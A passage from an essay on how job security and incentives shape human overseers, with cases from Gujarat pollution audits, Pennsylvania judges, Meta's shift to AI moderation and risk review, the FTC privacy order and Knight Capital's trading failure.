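Duflo and colleagues also expected the parts of the reform to depend on one another. Auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency if plants chose them, even with back-checks. If the researchers assigned the auditors but nobody repeated their measurements, a plant could still offer a bribe. Raising the fee alone would have let auditors keep the extra money and go on inventing figures.

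Some of the data suggest that pay and checking mattered apart from random assignment. When the bonuses began at the start of the second year, the pollution that auditors reported at treatment plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to control plants. Auditors had already been randomly assigned for a year, so assignment cannot explain the jump. This comparison is weaker than the main one because the researchers did not randomise the bonus, and something else could have changed at the same time.

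The other clue comes from the control group, where auditors reported more accurately after one of the control plants they had audited was back-checked, even though these plants still hired and paid them. Duflo and colleagues treat this evidence as tentative. If it is right, the risk of exposure can make replaceable auditors more honest without changing who employs them.

Auditors were still replaceable after the reform. They could no longer lose a client over an unwelcome report, but they could expect to lose their place in the scheme, or even their certificate, over a false one. In effect, the reform moved the power to punish auditors from the plants to people who wanted accurate readings and could check them. In Maskin and Tirole's terms, an auditor in this position looks more like a removable official with fast feedback than a judge with a secure post. Giving AI reviewers permanent jobs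 without ever checking their decisions would be quite different from this reform.

*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report for the funder 3ie, gives preliminary results from a companion experiment that sent more government inspectors to some plants. Recently retired staff of the regulator roughly doubled inspections, from two to four a year. They cited more violations, but the estimated fall in pollution was only about 0.1 standard deviations and was not statistically significant. The plants had not chosen these inspectors, so independence from the plant was not enough to produce a clear fall in pollution. The researchers' explanation is that several more steps still had to follow an inspection before a plant was penalized. AI reviewers could likewise have little effect if nobody can punish them but their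 objections go to a manager who rarely acts on them.

### Judges before an election

Researchers can use elections to see whether the same people decide differently as a vote that could end their jobs gets closer. Huber and Gordon (2004), in *Accountability and Coercion*, studied 22,095 sentences for aggravated assault, rape and robbery in Pennsylvania in the 1990s. Trial judges there face a yes-or-no vote every ten years, with no opponent on the ballot. Judges in the same district face this vote in different years, which helps separate the effect of a judge's own election from that of other local events.

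Judges gave longer sentences as their elections approached. A judge about to face the voters wanted to impose between 2.9 and 4.3 months more than a judge at the start of a term, depending on the statistical controls. The median sentence was about 12 months. Across all the cases, Huber and Gordon attribute at least 1,818 to 2,705 years of extra imprisonment to the approach of elections.

The 2.9-month estimate comes from comparing the same judges at different points in their terms, so it cannot be due to stricter judges replacing lenient ones. This is the strongest evidence in the study that incentives change how a given person decides.

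Huber and Gordon explain why elections push judges towards harsher sentences. Voters know very little about most cases, but they may hear about a prisoner who commits another crime after a short sentence. They are much less likely to learn that a sentence was too long, because nearly every prisoner says so. A judge who wants to stay in office therefore has more to fear from being lenient than from being harsh, even when voters would have favoured leniency had they sat through the trial.

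An AI overseer's manager also notices some mistakes more easily than others. A refusal that delays a product is obvious at once, while a wrong approval may do its damage slowly or to people the manager never meets. By the same reasoning, overseers who depend on that manager would tend to approve more. If the manager mostly hears about embarrassing errors that overseers let through, the overseers might start refusing too much.

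### Other explanations for the longer sentences

Huber and Gordon found that before a vote, judges' sentences changed most in the most liberal districts and showed no clear change in moderate and conservative ones. This doesn't fit the explanation that judges are more lenient than the public and adjust their sentences to public taste. If that were the reason, the biggest changes should appear in the most conservative districts, where a lenient judge has furthest to move.

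Even the harshest judges seem to have given sentences around two and a half months longer before elections. This is evidence against another explanation, that judges on both sides move towards the average voter and sentences lengthen overall because lenient judges outnumber harsh ones. If that were true, harsh judges would soften before elections. This evidence is less convincing than the comparison of judges with themselves, because it relies on age, sex and experience as a prosecutor to estimate how harsh a judge is.

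Experience explains more of the election effect. Judges may grow stricter the longer they serve, and they have always served longer near the end of a term than at its start. When Huber and Gordon controlled for years on the bench, the effect shrank to between 1.5 and 2.4 months but remained statistically significant.

Prosecutors also face elections, but theirs come every four years, so they cannot line up with the staggered ten-year terms of all the judges around them. Judges near re-election probably don't get worse cases either, since the effect also appears in Philadelphia, which assigns serious cases largely at random once judges have two or three years' experience.

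Very few of these judges lose their posts. Huber and Gordon point out that this does not prove the judges feel safe, because those who fear removal may avoid the decisions that would provoke it. Likewise, an employer's record of never dismissing a reviewer for refusing an AI system's output does not prove that refusing is safe, because reviewers may have been too afraid to refuse.

The study also cannot show which sentences were correct. Judges may be too harsh before elections or too lenient when the next vote is nine years away.

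### How common is the effect?

Pennsylvania is one of the few states where sentences clearly lengthen before elections. In *How Common are Electoral Cycles in Criminal Sentencing?*, Dippel and Poyker (2019) collected more than three million sentencing decisions from ten states and applied the same method to the serious crimes in each. They confirmed the effect in Pennsylvania, Washington and North Carolina, all of which earlier researchers had studied, but found little evidence of it in the six other states that elect judges. The estimates in those six states were positive, but only Minnesota's came close to statistical significance.

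This seriously limits what the Pennsylvania result can support. Dippel and Poyker suspect that researchers started with states where the problem was already known, partly because public concern may have led those states to digitise their records earlier. A reader who saw only the first few studies would have overestimated how often a threat to judges' jobs affects their sentencing.

The strongest predictors of whether a state had a sentencing cycle were how many donors gave to judicial campaigns and how often sitting judges faced a challenger. The formal rules for electing judges were weaker predictors. This is only a correlation across a small number of states, but it fits the idea that people respond more to a real chance of losing their job than to a rule that allows it. For AI overseers, a contract that allows dismissal at any time may matter less than whether the manager has a replacement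 waiting.

### Discrimination claims and appointed judges

Maskin and Tirole cite another study of American judges to support their theory that officials who can lose their posts pander. *Judicial Accountability and Economic Policy Outcomes* (Besley and Payne, 2003) compared the number of employment discrimination charges filed in 48 states between 1973 and 2000. Besley and Payne reasoned that workers would file more charges where courts were more likely to side with them, and that elected judges would be more eager to please workers, who outnumber employers at the polls.

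States that only appointed their judges did have fewer discrimination charges. After adjusting for the local economy and population, the gap was about 60% of the average number of charges per person. It was smaller for sex and disability discrimination, but for race it was as large as the average itself. It is hard to believe that the method of choosing judges could have such a large effect on its own, so the estimate for race probably also reflects other differences between states.

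To separate the effect of facing voters from the effect of how judges are first chosen, Besley and Payne looked at 15 states with a mixed system, in which the governor appoints a judge and voters later decide whether to keep them. These states had at least as many charges as states that elected judges from the start. If the governor's choice of judge were what mattered, they should have resembled the states that only appoint. Besley and Payne conclude that facing re-election matters more than how a judge first got the job, though they admit they cannot fully explain why the mixed system had such a large effect.

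This evidence is much less direct than the sentencing data. The study measures charges, which are complaints that workers file with a government agency, and most never reach a judge. It doesn't measure rulings, so it has to assume that workers have a fair idea of how courts in their state decide. It mainly compares neighbouring states, because few states changed how they select judges during the period. The later journal version, *Implementation of Anti-Discrimination Policy* (Besley, 2013), also reports significantly fewer charges in states that appoint judges, and presents this as a question of correlation.

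Even if elected judges favour workers, calling this pandering assumes they are wrong to. Besley and Payne note that appointing judges may protect employers from populist courts but may also let discrimination continue. The study is therefore stronger evidence that job incentives influence courts than that they make courts worse.

### Job-centre clerks in Poland

The Polish job centres described earlier used an actual algorithm, but the evidence on what caused people's behaviour there is much weaker. According to HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, the interview used to profile each jobseeker had questions that sounded open-ended, but the clerk had to pick answers from a fixed list. The question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 possible answers. The system put 2% of unemployed people in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

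Clerks could change the result, but AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, reported in 2019 that they had questioned fewer than one in a hundred of the algorithm's decisions. The group said the reasons included clerks' lack of time, their fear of repercussions from supervisors and their belief that the algorithm was objective.

There are good reasons to doubt that the profiles were accurate enough to explain why clerks changed fewer than one in a hundred. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the tool failed basic methodological standards. It relied on unreliable data about jobseekers and misapplied a psychometric model, and its designers fitted the formula to their prior assumptions. If one profile in ten was wrong, for example, the clerks corrected fewer than a tenth of the errors, even assuming every change they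 made was right.

However, the official count may understate how often clerks disagreed with the tool. Clerks entered the answers themselves, so one who expected an unsuitable profile could have chosen a different answer from the list instead of overriding the profile later. This resistance would not appear in override records. Changing an answer would also be a poor substitute for a veto, because it leaves no evidence that the tool was wrong.

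Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital-rights organisation, used statistics from 100 labour offices and interviews with officials and unemployed people for its report on the system. Such evidence can show that overrides were rare and that some clerks feared their supervisors, but not how many more profiles those clerks would have changed if they had felt safe.

Trust in the technology may have been just as important. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* (2020) describes the profiling system as supposedly neutral and purely technical, and argues that such tools often escape scrutiny. A clerk who sees the score as a technical fact has no reason to override it, even with better job protection.

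Clerks who overrode the tool were not necessarily departing from the rules, either. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) traces discrepancies between Polish law and the algorithm, along with behind-the-scenes decisions made during its development. Where the law and the algorithm differed, a clerk who accepted the profile might have been following the software instead of the law.

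### Targets at naviHealth

The dispute over naviHealth involves a more explicit link between agreeing with an algorithm and keeping a job. NaviHealth managed care after hospital stays for members of Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the standard US public insurance for older people. UnitedHealth Group bought the company in 2020. NaviHealth's software, nH Predict, estimated how long a patient would need to stay in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre.

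In November 2023 the health news outlet STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length the algorithm predicted. The previous target was 3%. Staff who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal, according to STAT, which drew on internal documents and interviews with former employees.

A target like this penalises disagreement whether or not it is justified, which gives staff a reason to follow the algorithm even when they can see that it is wrong. An employee who spots that the prediction is too short for a patient with complications moves away from the target, and so does one who extends a stay by mistake. The employer could instead have checked whether the disputed predictions turned out to be right, and judged staff on that.

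UnitedHealth denied that the tool made coverage decisions. It said nH Predict was a guide to help families and care providers understand what a patient might need, and that coverage depended on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan. Both accounts could be partly true. Even if the software had no formal authority over coverage, performance targets could give it a lot of influence over the people who prepared the cases.

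Families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in the federal court in Minnesota the same month. In February 2025 the judge dismissed five of the seven claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to continue. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal claim. So the ruling did not establish that the algorithm had replaced medical judgement, or that any employee had shortened a stay against their own judgement.

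The lawsuit also alleges that patients won more than 90% of their appeals against denials. But according to the complaint, only a tiny fraction of patients appealed, and those with strong cases may have been more likely to do so, so the figure can't be applied to all denials. The reported targets are better evidence about replaceability because they directly describe the pressure on staff. To measure the effect of that pressure, researchers would need records of how the same employees handled similar patients before and after the target tightened from 3% to 1%.

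### Screeners who overruled faulty scores

People who review an algorithm's recommendations sometimes reject them. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A tool gives each report a risk score based on the family's administrative records.

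For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to show some wrong scores. The researchers later worked out the correct scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Staff changed their behaviour when the county introduced the tool, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding the recommendation needed a supervisor's approval.

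The fault gives this study an advantage over the Polish statistics, because the researchers had a corrected score for each case. That score is still only a statistical estimate of risk, so it can't establish whether a particular child was in danger. The result shows that staff could detect many misleading scores, but not that they made the right decision every time they disagreed with a score.

The screeners heard what the caller said and could look at records about the family, so they might notice a score that clashed with the rest of the case. A reviewer who saw only the algorithm's output would have been much less likely to notice the fault.

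The study did not vary the screeners' job security, so it cannot prove that they overruled the tool because they felt safe. It does show that people sometimes reject an algorithm's recommendations even when they need a supervisor's approval to do so. Asking for approval takes time and may be awkward, but it need not threaten anyone's job if the supervisor is willing to give it. A clerk in a Polish office where the manager had banned overrides could have spotted just as many errors but would have had nobody to approve the corrections.

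## What happened to the power of content moderators and platform risk reviewers?

The Allegheny screeners could overrule a faulty score because every report still reached a person. On the big social media platforms, fewer and fewer decisions reach a person. This affects both content moderators, who decide whether individual posts break a platform's rules, and risk reviewers, who examine new features before launch for dangers such as leaks of personal data or harm to children. At Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, a moderator could at most hold up a post, while a risk reviewer could hold up a product with billions of users.

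### What a moderator can refuse

A moderator works through a queue of posts that users have reported or software has flagged, and decides whether each one breaks the platform's written policy. Many of Meta's moderators work for outsourcing firms such as Accenture, which Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names as one of Meta's suppliers.

Managers usually score moderators on how often an auditor agrees with them. The journalist Casey Newton reported in *The Trauma Floor* (2019) that at a Facebook moderation site in Phoenix, an auditor rechecked a sample of each moderator's decisions every week. Facebook's target was 95% accuracy, and moderators could lose their jobs over a handful of errors a week.

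If the auditor samples 60 decisions a week, a 95% target allows three disagreements. A moderator might see a joke that the policy forbids if read literally, and be sure that the policy's writers never meant to ban it. Leaving the joke up could use one of the three. The moderator is in the position of Prendergast's "yes men", because the score measures only agreement with the auditor. But a platform needs some measure of consistency, since users would have good reason to complain if whether a post stayed up depended on which moderator reviewed it.

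Moderators have a veto only in a narrow sense. If software flags a post and waits for a person to confirm the removal, the moderator can keep the post up by marking it acceptable. But the moderator cannot refuse to apply the policy, and a colleague who handles appeals can reverse the decision. Moderators have authority mostly over posts, such as satire or new slang, where the written rule doesn't settle the matter and the auditor probably won't check.

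Software reduced moderators' authority before it replaced any of them. According to Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023), Facebook warned in March 2020 that it was short of moderators, that it would rely more on AI to sort users' reports, and that nobody would review some of them. Three years later, it was still sending some users a similar message when its automated tools rated their reports as lower risk. This bypassed moderators without changing their jobs or instructions, because they can't disagree with the handling of a report that never enters their queue.

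### A change of contractor in Kenya

From 2019 the outsourcing firm Sama moderated Facebook posts from much of sub-Saharan Africa at an office in Nairobi. *TIME* reported in 2022 that some moderators took home as little as $1.50 an hour. Daniel Motaung, a moderator there, lost his job in 2019 after trying to organise a union, and he sued Sama and Meta in 2022.

In January 2023 Sama announced that it would stop moderating content and lay off about 260 moderators. Meta gave the work to another contractor, Majorel. More than 180 of the moderators went to court, alleging that the dismissals were unlawful, that they were punishment for organising, and that Majorel was turning away applicants who had worked for Sama. Sama blamed the economic climate. Meta argued that it had never employed the moderators and that Kenyan courts had no power over it. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal allowed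 the cases to go ahead in Kenya, but it did not decide whether the allegations were true.

Here other people replaced moderators on a large scale, which is evidence of how replaceable outsourced reviewers are. A company can end the work of hundreds of them by moving a contract, without dismissing anyone itself. Employment law may make it hard for the contractor to sack a moderator unfairly, but the client can still send its posts elsewhere. The case is poor evidence that Meta wanted more compliant decisions about posts, because the dispute was about pay, unions and working conditions, and nobody has shown that Majorel's staff judged posts differently.

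The working conditions also affected how well moderators could do the job. In 2024 their lawyers filed reports by a Nairobi psychiatrist who had diagnosed more than 140 moderators with post-traumatic stress disorder. Long before their jobs end, people who spend their shifts watching killings and child abuse may lose the self-control that effective oversight requires.

### TikTok's cuts in Berlin and London

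In 2025, TikTok planned to close a trust and safety team of about 150 people in Berlin and pass its work to AI and outside contractors. The staff went on strike in July. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that in August 2025 the company announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London. Part of their work was to move to other offices and outside firms, so TikTok was replacing its moderators with other people as well as software.

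TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them through automated detection. The human share, about 3%, was still some 5.6 million videos, or roughly 62,000 a day. Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years, told Elton that moderators protect the public from what the algorithm misses, and that they remove content involving terrorism, sexual exploitation of children and self-harm. The 97% figure covers only removals, so it leaves out the videos that moderators reviewed and decided to keep, which is where a human veto over the software would show up.

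### Meta's shift to language models

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI systems "over the next few years" to enforce its content rules, and rely less on outside vendors. It promised to switch to each system only once that system had consistently outperformed existing methods. People would still write the policies, train and evaluate the systems, and make the most serious decisions.

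Meta described the last of these promises in two ways. In its announcement, Meta wrote that people would "continue to play a key role" in decisions such as appeals by users whose accounts the company had disabled. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), published at the same time, Meta wrote that people make the final decision on those appeals. The second description gives reviewers a veto over the software, while the first would also be true if they only gave advice.

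The change went faster than "the next few years" suggests. In June 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that large language models had taken over about half of Meta's human review requests, and that the share would pass 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. Summaries of the article differ on when the models reached half. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* puts it in 2025. A Chinese summary, 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), cites people familiar with the matter who put it in "this year" (2026). heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) says only that it had already happened.

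The later date is more plausible because Meta said in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), published in March, that it was only beginning to deploy the more advanced systems. Some substitution started earlier. By May 2025, Meta was using language models to remove posts from the review queue when it was "highly confident" that they broke no rules. But if the Chinese summary is right, Meta handed about half of its human review requests to AI in under six months.

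The figure counts requests for human review, so it doesn't mean that half the moderators had left or that AI had previously handled none of the work. Job losses followed, and heise reports that the first to go would be contractors whose agreements Meta did not renew. Meta also cut 8,000 of its own jobs in May 2026, and APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* notes that these included staff on its integrity teams, which deal with harmful content. The *Financial Times* put the expected savings from AI moderation at billions of dollars a year. Meta denied that cost was the motive and said the models did better work.

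Moderators helped to make themselves replaceable, because Meta trained its models partly on decisions that human reviewers had made in appeals. This lowers the value of a trusted overseer, *V* in the model adapted from Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, because Meta's models now capture much of what the overseer knows. Those models will go out of date as slang and scams change, and Meta will then need new human judgements to correct them. That gives a small group of experienced reviewers some lasting value, but not the thousands who once worked through the queues.

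### Fewer mistakes on average

Meta says its language models make 13% fewer mistakes than people when they act against content that breaks its rules, and find 10% more actual violations. It gave these figures to the *Financial Times* in June 2026, and gave the same figures to *The Guardian* in November as the result of its "latest tests".

The results for particular tasks are more impressive. According to Meta, an AI system in early tests caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Another system stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Some of these successes depend on things a person would struggle to do. One system prevented an account theft by connecting a login from a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile, each of which would look harmless to a reviewer on its own.

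But employees who spoke to *The Guardian* called the change "a mess", according to the summary in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). They said the systems often missed nuance and took down posts that broke no rules, particularly in languages other than English. Some teams had shrunk by half, and one employee who tried to contact certain teams about a problem found that they no longer existed. Users with complicated cases found it harder to reach anyone who could help.

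Both accounts could be accurate. An average over all content mostly reflects the most common kinds, and a complicated appeal about satire in a less widely spoken language barely affects it. If Meta's tests are comparable, a 60% cut in mistakes on sexual solicitation and a 13% cut overall mean that the gains elsewhere were much smaller, and the models may do worse than people on some kinds of post. Meta's rule of waiting until a system beats existing methods should prevent that, but critics inside the company told the *Financial Times* that the rollout was too fast and that Meta had too few ways to measure performance. Meta rejected this criticism.

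Neither side's evidence is strong. A few anonymous employees can show that serious mistakes happen, but not how often, and people whose colleagues have just lost their jobs may judge the replacement harshly. Meta has a financial interest in the result and has released two averages without the tests behind them. The co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, asked for those tests in March. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcomed the possible benefits, including fewer wrongful removals and less exposure of human reviewers to horrific material, but also called for independent oversight and urged Meta to publish results showing how the models perform across cultures and in conflict zones.

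Even a very low error rate gives many people a reason to appeal. Meta reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items posted on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. At 0.1%, 200 billion items would mean 200 million wrong removals. Late in 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals. Unlike a careless moderator, who affects only one queue, a fault in shared software can affect users everywhere at once until people notice it and switch it off.

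It may also become harder to tell how well the software is working. Meta estimates how much forbidden content remains on its platforms by labelling samples of what users see. Late in 2025, its estimate for nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% of views. Meta said this was because it had changed how it trained reviewers and organised their work, which affected how they labelled the samples. It has since started using AI to help with this measurement. If similar models both remove posts and label the samples, a type of post they don't recognise will stay up and go uncounted.

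### How risk reviewers lost the default

Meta's risk reviewers had something much closer to a full veto. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), published by the US broadcaster NPR, reported that under the old process a new feature could not go out to users until these reviewers had approved it. If they did nothing, the launch had to wait. People carried out almost all of these reviews, but nobody outside Meta knows how often they refused or how often executives overruled them.

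Meta phased in a new risk review process during April and May 2025. The product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and usually gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which identifies the risks and sets requirements for addressing them. The team itself must verify before launch that it has met them. A person may still review a project that involves new risks or on which the team wants more feedback, but this no longer happens by default, and the product team decides whether to ask for it. According to internal documents that Allyn and Bond obtained, Meta would soon automate up to 90% of all risk assessments.

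This both replaces reviewers with an automated check and bypasses them. The software takes over routine approvals, and the remaining assessors keep their jobs but see only what others send them. Those people have little reason to send much. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company does not mainly evaluate them on privacy. Meta evaluates product teams on how quickly they launch. Krieger added that some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks.

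Suppose, as an invented example, that product teams submit 1,000 projects a year and that under the old process, assessors blocked or changed 100 of them. Under the new process, only 100 projects reach the assessors, who block or change 30. Their override rate has tripled, from 10% to 30%, because the projects they see are riskier on average. Anyone who tracked only that rate would conclude that the assessors had become more powerful, even though they now intervene in 30 projects instead of 100.

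Whether users are worse off depends on the other 70 projects. If the AI system imposes the same changes that the assessors would have demanded, users lose nothing and get new features sooner. If a team plays down a risk in its questionnaire, or overlooks it, the system may never detect it. A human assessor also depends on what the team discloses, but can ask an awkward question that isn't on the form.

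Meta said in 2025 that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and would still use human expertise for "novel and complex issues". But the documents showed that it was also considering automation for sensitive areas such as AI safety, risks to young people, and the spread of violent content and falsehoods. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for ten years, told NPR that automation could reduce duplicated effort and that a company wanting both speed and quality would need more AI. But she thought people should still check the systems.

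Meta also said that it audits the automated decisions on projects that no person has assessed. These audits could be a serious safeguard, but they would need some consequence like the one in the Gujarat reform to have a similar effect. In that reform, outsiders did the back-checks and the auditors' pay came to depend on the results.

An auditor who reviews a feature after launch has to persuade someone to withdraw a product that may be popular, whereas the old assessors only had to withhold their approval. An audit can improve later decisions by exposing a flaw in the system, but the auditor can't stop the decision under review without the power to suspend the feature.

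In March 2026 Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, described a more developed version of the process in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*. He writes that Meta carries out tens of thousands of risk reviews a year, and that experts used to spend hours gathering information and filling in standard forms before a review could start. The AI system now does much of that. It also scans product proposals during development and looks for gaps in the code, so it should depend less on a team's own description of its project. Meta's stated aim is a culture in which manual processes are "the fallback — not the default".

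According to Protti, the AI does a first pass in most cases while experts are "double checking for accuracy". Experts who check every result before launch and can reject it still have a veto, although they may trust the AI too readily. If they check only a sample, they have no veto over the rest. If 90% of 30,000 yearly reviews were automated, people would by default see 3,000 projects, and the other 27,000 would go ahead without human review unless experts happened to sample them.

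The change did not apply equally everywhere. An internal announcement said that Meta's European headquarters in Ireland would keep making decisions about products and user data in the European Union, where the company must follow stricter rules such as the Digital Services Act.

### What the 2019 settlement protected

Meta made these changes while under a government order that gives some of its overseers unusually strong protection from removal, by limiting who may dismiss them and for what reasons. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Facebook, as Meta was then called, of breaking a 2012 agreement by deceiving users about their privacy. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and to reorganise how it made privacy decisions for the next 20 years. FTC (2019) said this would end Mark Zuckerberg's "unfettered control" over those decisions. The commissioners approved the deal three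 to two.

The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) required Facebook to create an independent privacy committee of board members who were neither executives nor employees and had no other ties that would interfere with their judgement. Facebook also had to appoint compliance officers to run its privacy programme and hire an outside assessor to examine it every two years.

| Role | What it takes to remove the person |
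|---|---|
| Compliance officer | A majority vote of the privacy committee |
| Outside assessor | A majority vote of the privacy committee, and FTC approval of whoever takes over |
| Privacy committee member, because of good-faith committee work | Two-thirds of shareholders' votes |
| Employee who reviews individual products | No special rule |

The Commission's press release describes the third rule as requiring a supermajority of the board of directors, but the charter amendment attached to the order requires two-thirds of the voting power of the shares. The difference matters because Zuckerberg has long controlled more than half of the votes but less than two-thirds, so he could not remove a committee member on these grounds by himself. The amendment also bars the company from avoiding the rule by removing a member under another pretext.

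These are much better terms than most overseers have. Zuckerberg can't simply fire a compliance officer who refuses to sign a quarterly statement that the company is complying with the order. The officer also has a strong reason to refuse to sign a false statement, since signing one can bring civil and criminal penalties. In Maskin and Tirole's terms, the order narrows the gap in job security between approving and refusing, at least where the chief executive is concerned.

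The rules for the reviews themselves are much looser. The FTC order requires Facebook to carry out a privacy review before it introduces any new or modified product, service or practice, and to record the result, but it does not require a person to do the review. Under the order, the review leads to a "decision or recommendation", and the company can reject a recommendation. If a product poses a material privacy risk, the company must record any known safeguards it chose not to use and explain why. It may also adjust the programme to take account of "new or more efficient technological or operational methods".

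So Meta could move most reviews from people to software without dismissing any protected officer. The order requires the chief privacy officer for products to be one of those officers. Protti held that post when writing about the programme in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* in 2021, and in March 2025 told staff that Meta was "empowering product teams" by automating risk reviews. An officer whom the chief executive cannot easily remove can oppose such a change, but may also believe in it.

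The outside assessor's first report, as Protti summarised it, recommended strengthening privacy safeguards with technology that built on the company's skill in automation, so automation was not obviously a way of evading the settlement. The report also recommended making the privacy organisation more effective as an independent compliance function. Software can carry out the first recommendation but undermine the second if the teams that want to launch also decide when an independent person reviews their work.

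The order does provide a way to check whether that has happened. Every quarter the compliance officers must give the chief executive and the assessor a list of all the privacy decisions made in reviews, and the FTC can ask for a copy. If the share of rejected products fell sharply after April 2025, these lists should show it. The assessor could then give a sample of the automated approvals to experienced reviewers who don't know what the software decided. But the order covers only the privacy and security of users' information, not Meta's reviews of whether a new feature would spread violence or falsehoods. The people who do those reviews have neither a protected post nor a guaranteed place in the process.

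## Who can stop a trading algorithm, and who can overrule them?

Meta could largely choose which product reviews needed a person. Firms that trade by algorithm have less freedom, because EU and US rules specify which checks an automated order must pass and sometimes who must run them. When these checks fail, regulators often publish a nearly minute-by-minute account, so trading offers unusually detailed evidence on who could have stopped a system and why they didn't.

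### How an order reaches the market

Suppose a bank's trader wants to sell shares in 300 companies and enters the list in an order management system. The system checks the list against pre-trade limits, such as a maximum value for each order. A limit can be a hard block, which the trader cannot override, or a soft block, a warning that the trader can dismiss.

Orders that get through go to a trading algorithm. It usually splits them into small pieces and sends them to exchanges over several hours, because one huge sale would push the price down. During this time, software can suspend an order, for example if the share price moves too far, and staff watch for alerts. The last resort is the kill switch, which cancels orders that have not yet traded but cannot undo completed trades.

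The EU's detailed rules on algorithmic trading are in Regulatory Technical Standard 6 (RTS 6), formally the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). RTS 6 supplements MiFID II, the main EU law on investment firms. The UK kept RTS 6 after leaving the EU.

| Control | Who is in charge under RTS 6 | What makes trading stop |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limits on price, value, volume and messages | The firm. Exceptions need a check by risk management and approval by a designated person | Software blocks the order |
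| Cap on repeated executions | A designated staff member, who decides when to restart | Software switches the system off |
| Live monitoring | The trader in charge of the algorithm and an independent risk function | Someone notices an alert and acts |
| Kill function | Whoever the firm gives access to | Someone decides to use it |

A pre-trade limit or a cap on repeated executions stops trading even if no one acts, much as a launch at Meta once had to wait if the risk reviewers did nothing. If the safeguard is live monitoring or a kill switch, trading continues until someone acts.

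### What the rules say about people

RTS 6 requires that compliance staff, who check that the firm obeys the rules, always have either direct access to the kill switch or contact with someone who has access. A firm can therefore comply by giving them that person's phone number. Compliance staff must also have "sufficient authority to challenge" the staff responsible for an algorithm when trading looks disorderly or abusive, but this only lets them comment, and the trader may still refuse to stop.

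Independent staff who monitor trading must not report to the trader they monitor. This protects them from the trader, but the articles on staffing, compliance and monitoring do not restrict who else may dismiss them, so a senior executive who wants a trade to go ahead could still replace the person who objects to it.

The US equivalent is Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010 for brokers with direct access to exchanges. These brokers must have controls that prevent mistaken orders and orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. The broker must also have direct and exclusive authority over the controls, so a customer who trades through the broker's connection cannot loosen them.

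Under a similar provision in RTS 6, a firm that gives clients direct electronic access to a market must be "solely entitled" to set or change the limits on those clients. These provisions are most useful when the trader and the person who sets the limit work for different companies, which is not the case when a firm trades with its own money.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital, a US broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its order router sent millions of unwanted orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The account below comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

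In the days before, Knight had installed new code on the router, but a technician missed one of the router's eight servers. That server still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a setting that Knight had reused for the new code switched the old program on. The program used to count the shares it traded and stop when a customer's order was complete. Knight had moved the counting function in 2005 without retesting the program, so it kept trading after orders were complete. The server produced 4 million trades from 212 small customer orders.

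Staff had some warning. Between 8:01 and 9:30, when the market opened, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that named the router and an error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and employees generally didn't read them.

Soon after the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit was not connected to the router. The monitoring screen did not display it either, so anyone watching had to know it already, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. The unwanted positions eventually came to about $6.65 billion.

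Knight's technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which made those servers run the old program too. The SEC concluded that Knight needed to give its technology staff clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

Most of these were failures of information and design. The SEC describes no employee who tried to disconnect the router and was refused, or who kept quiet to protect their job. The gap in authority was that staff had no procedure for when to disconnect it. The router handled at least 1% of US share trading, and an engineer without instructions may well have preferred to try a repair before shutting it down. Guaranteeing that engineer's job would probably not have helped much. An automatic limit on the firm's total position would have, because nobody would have needed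 to decide whether to stop trading.

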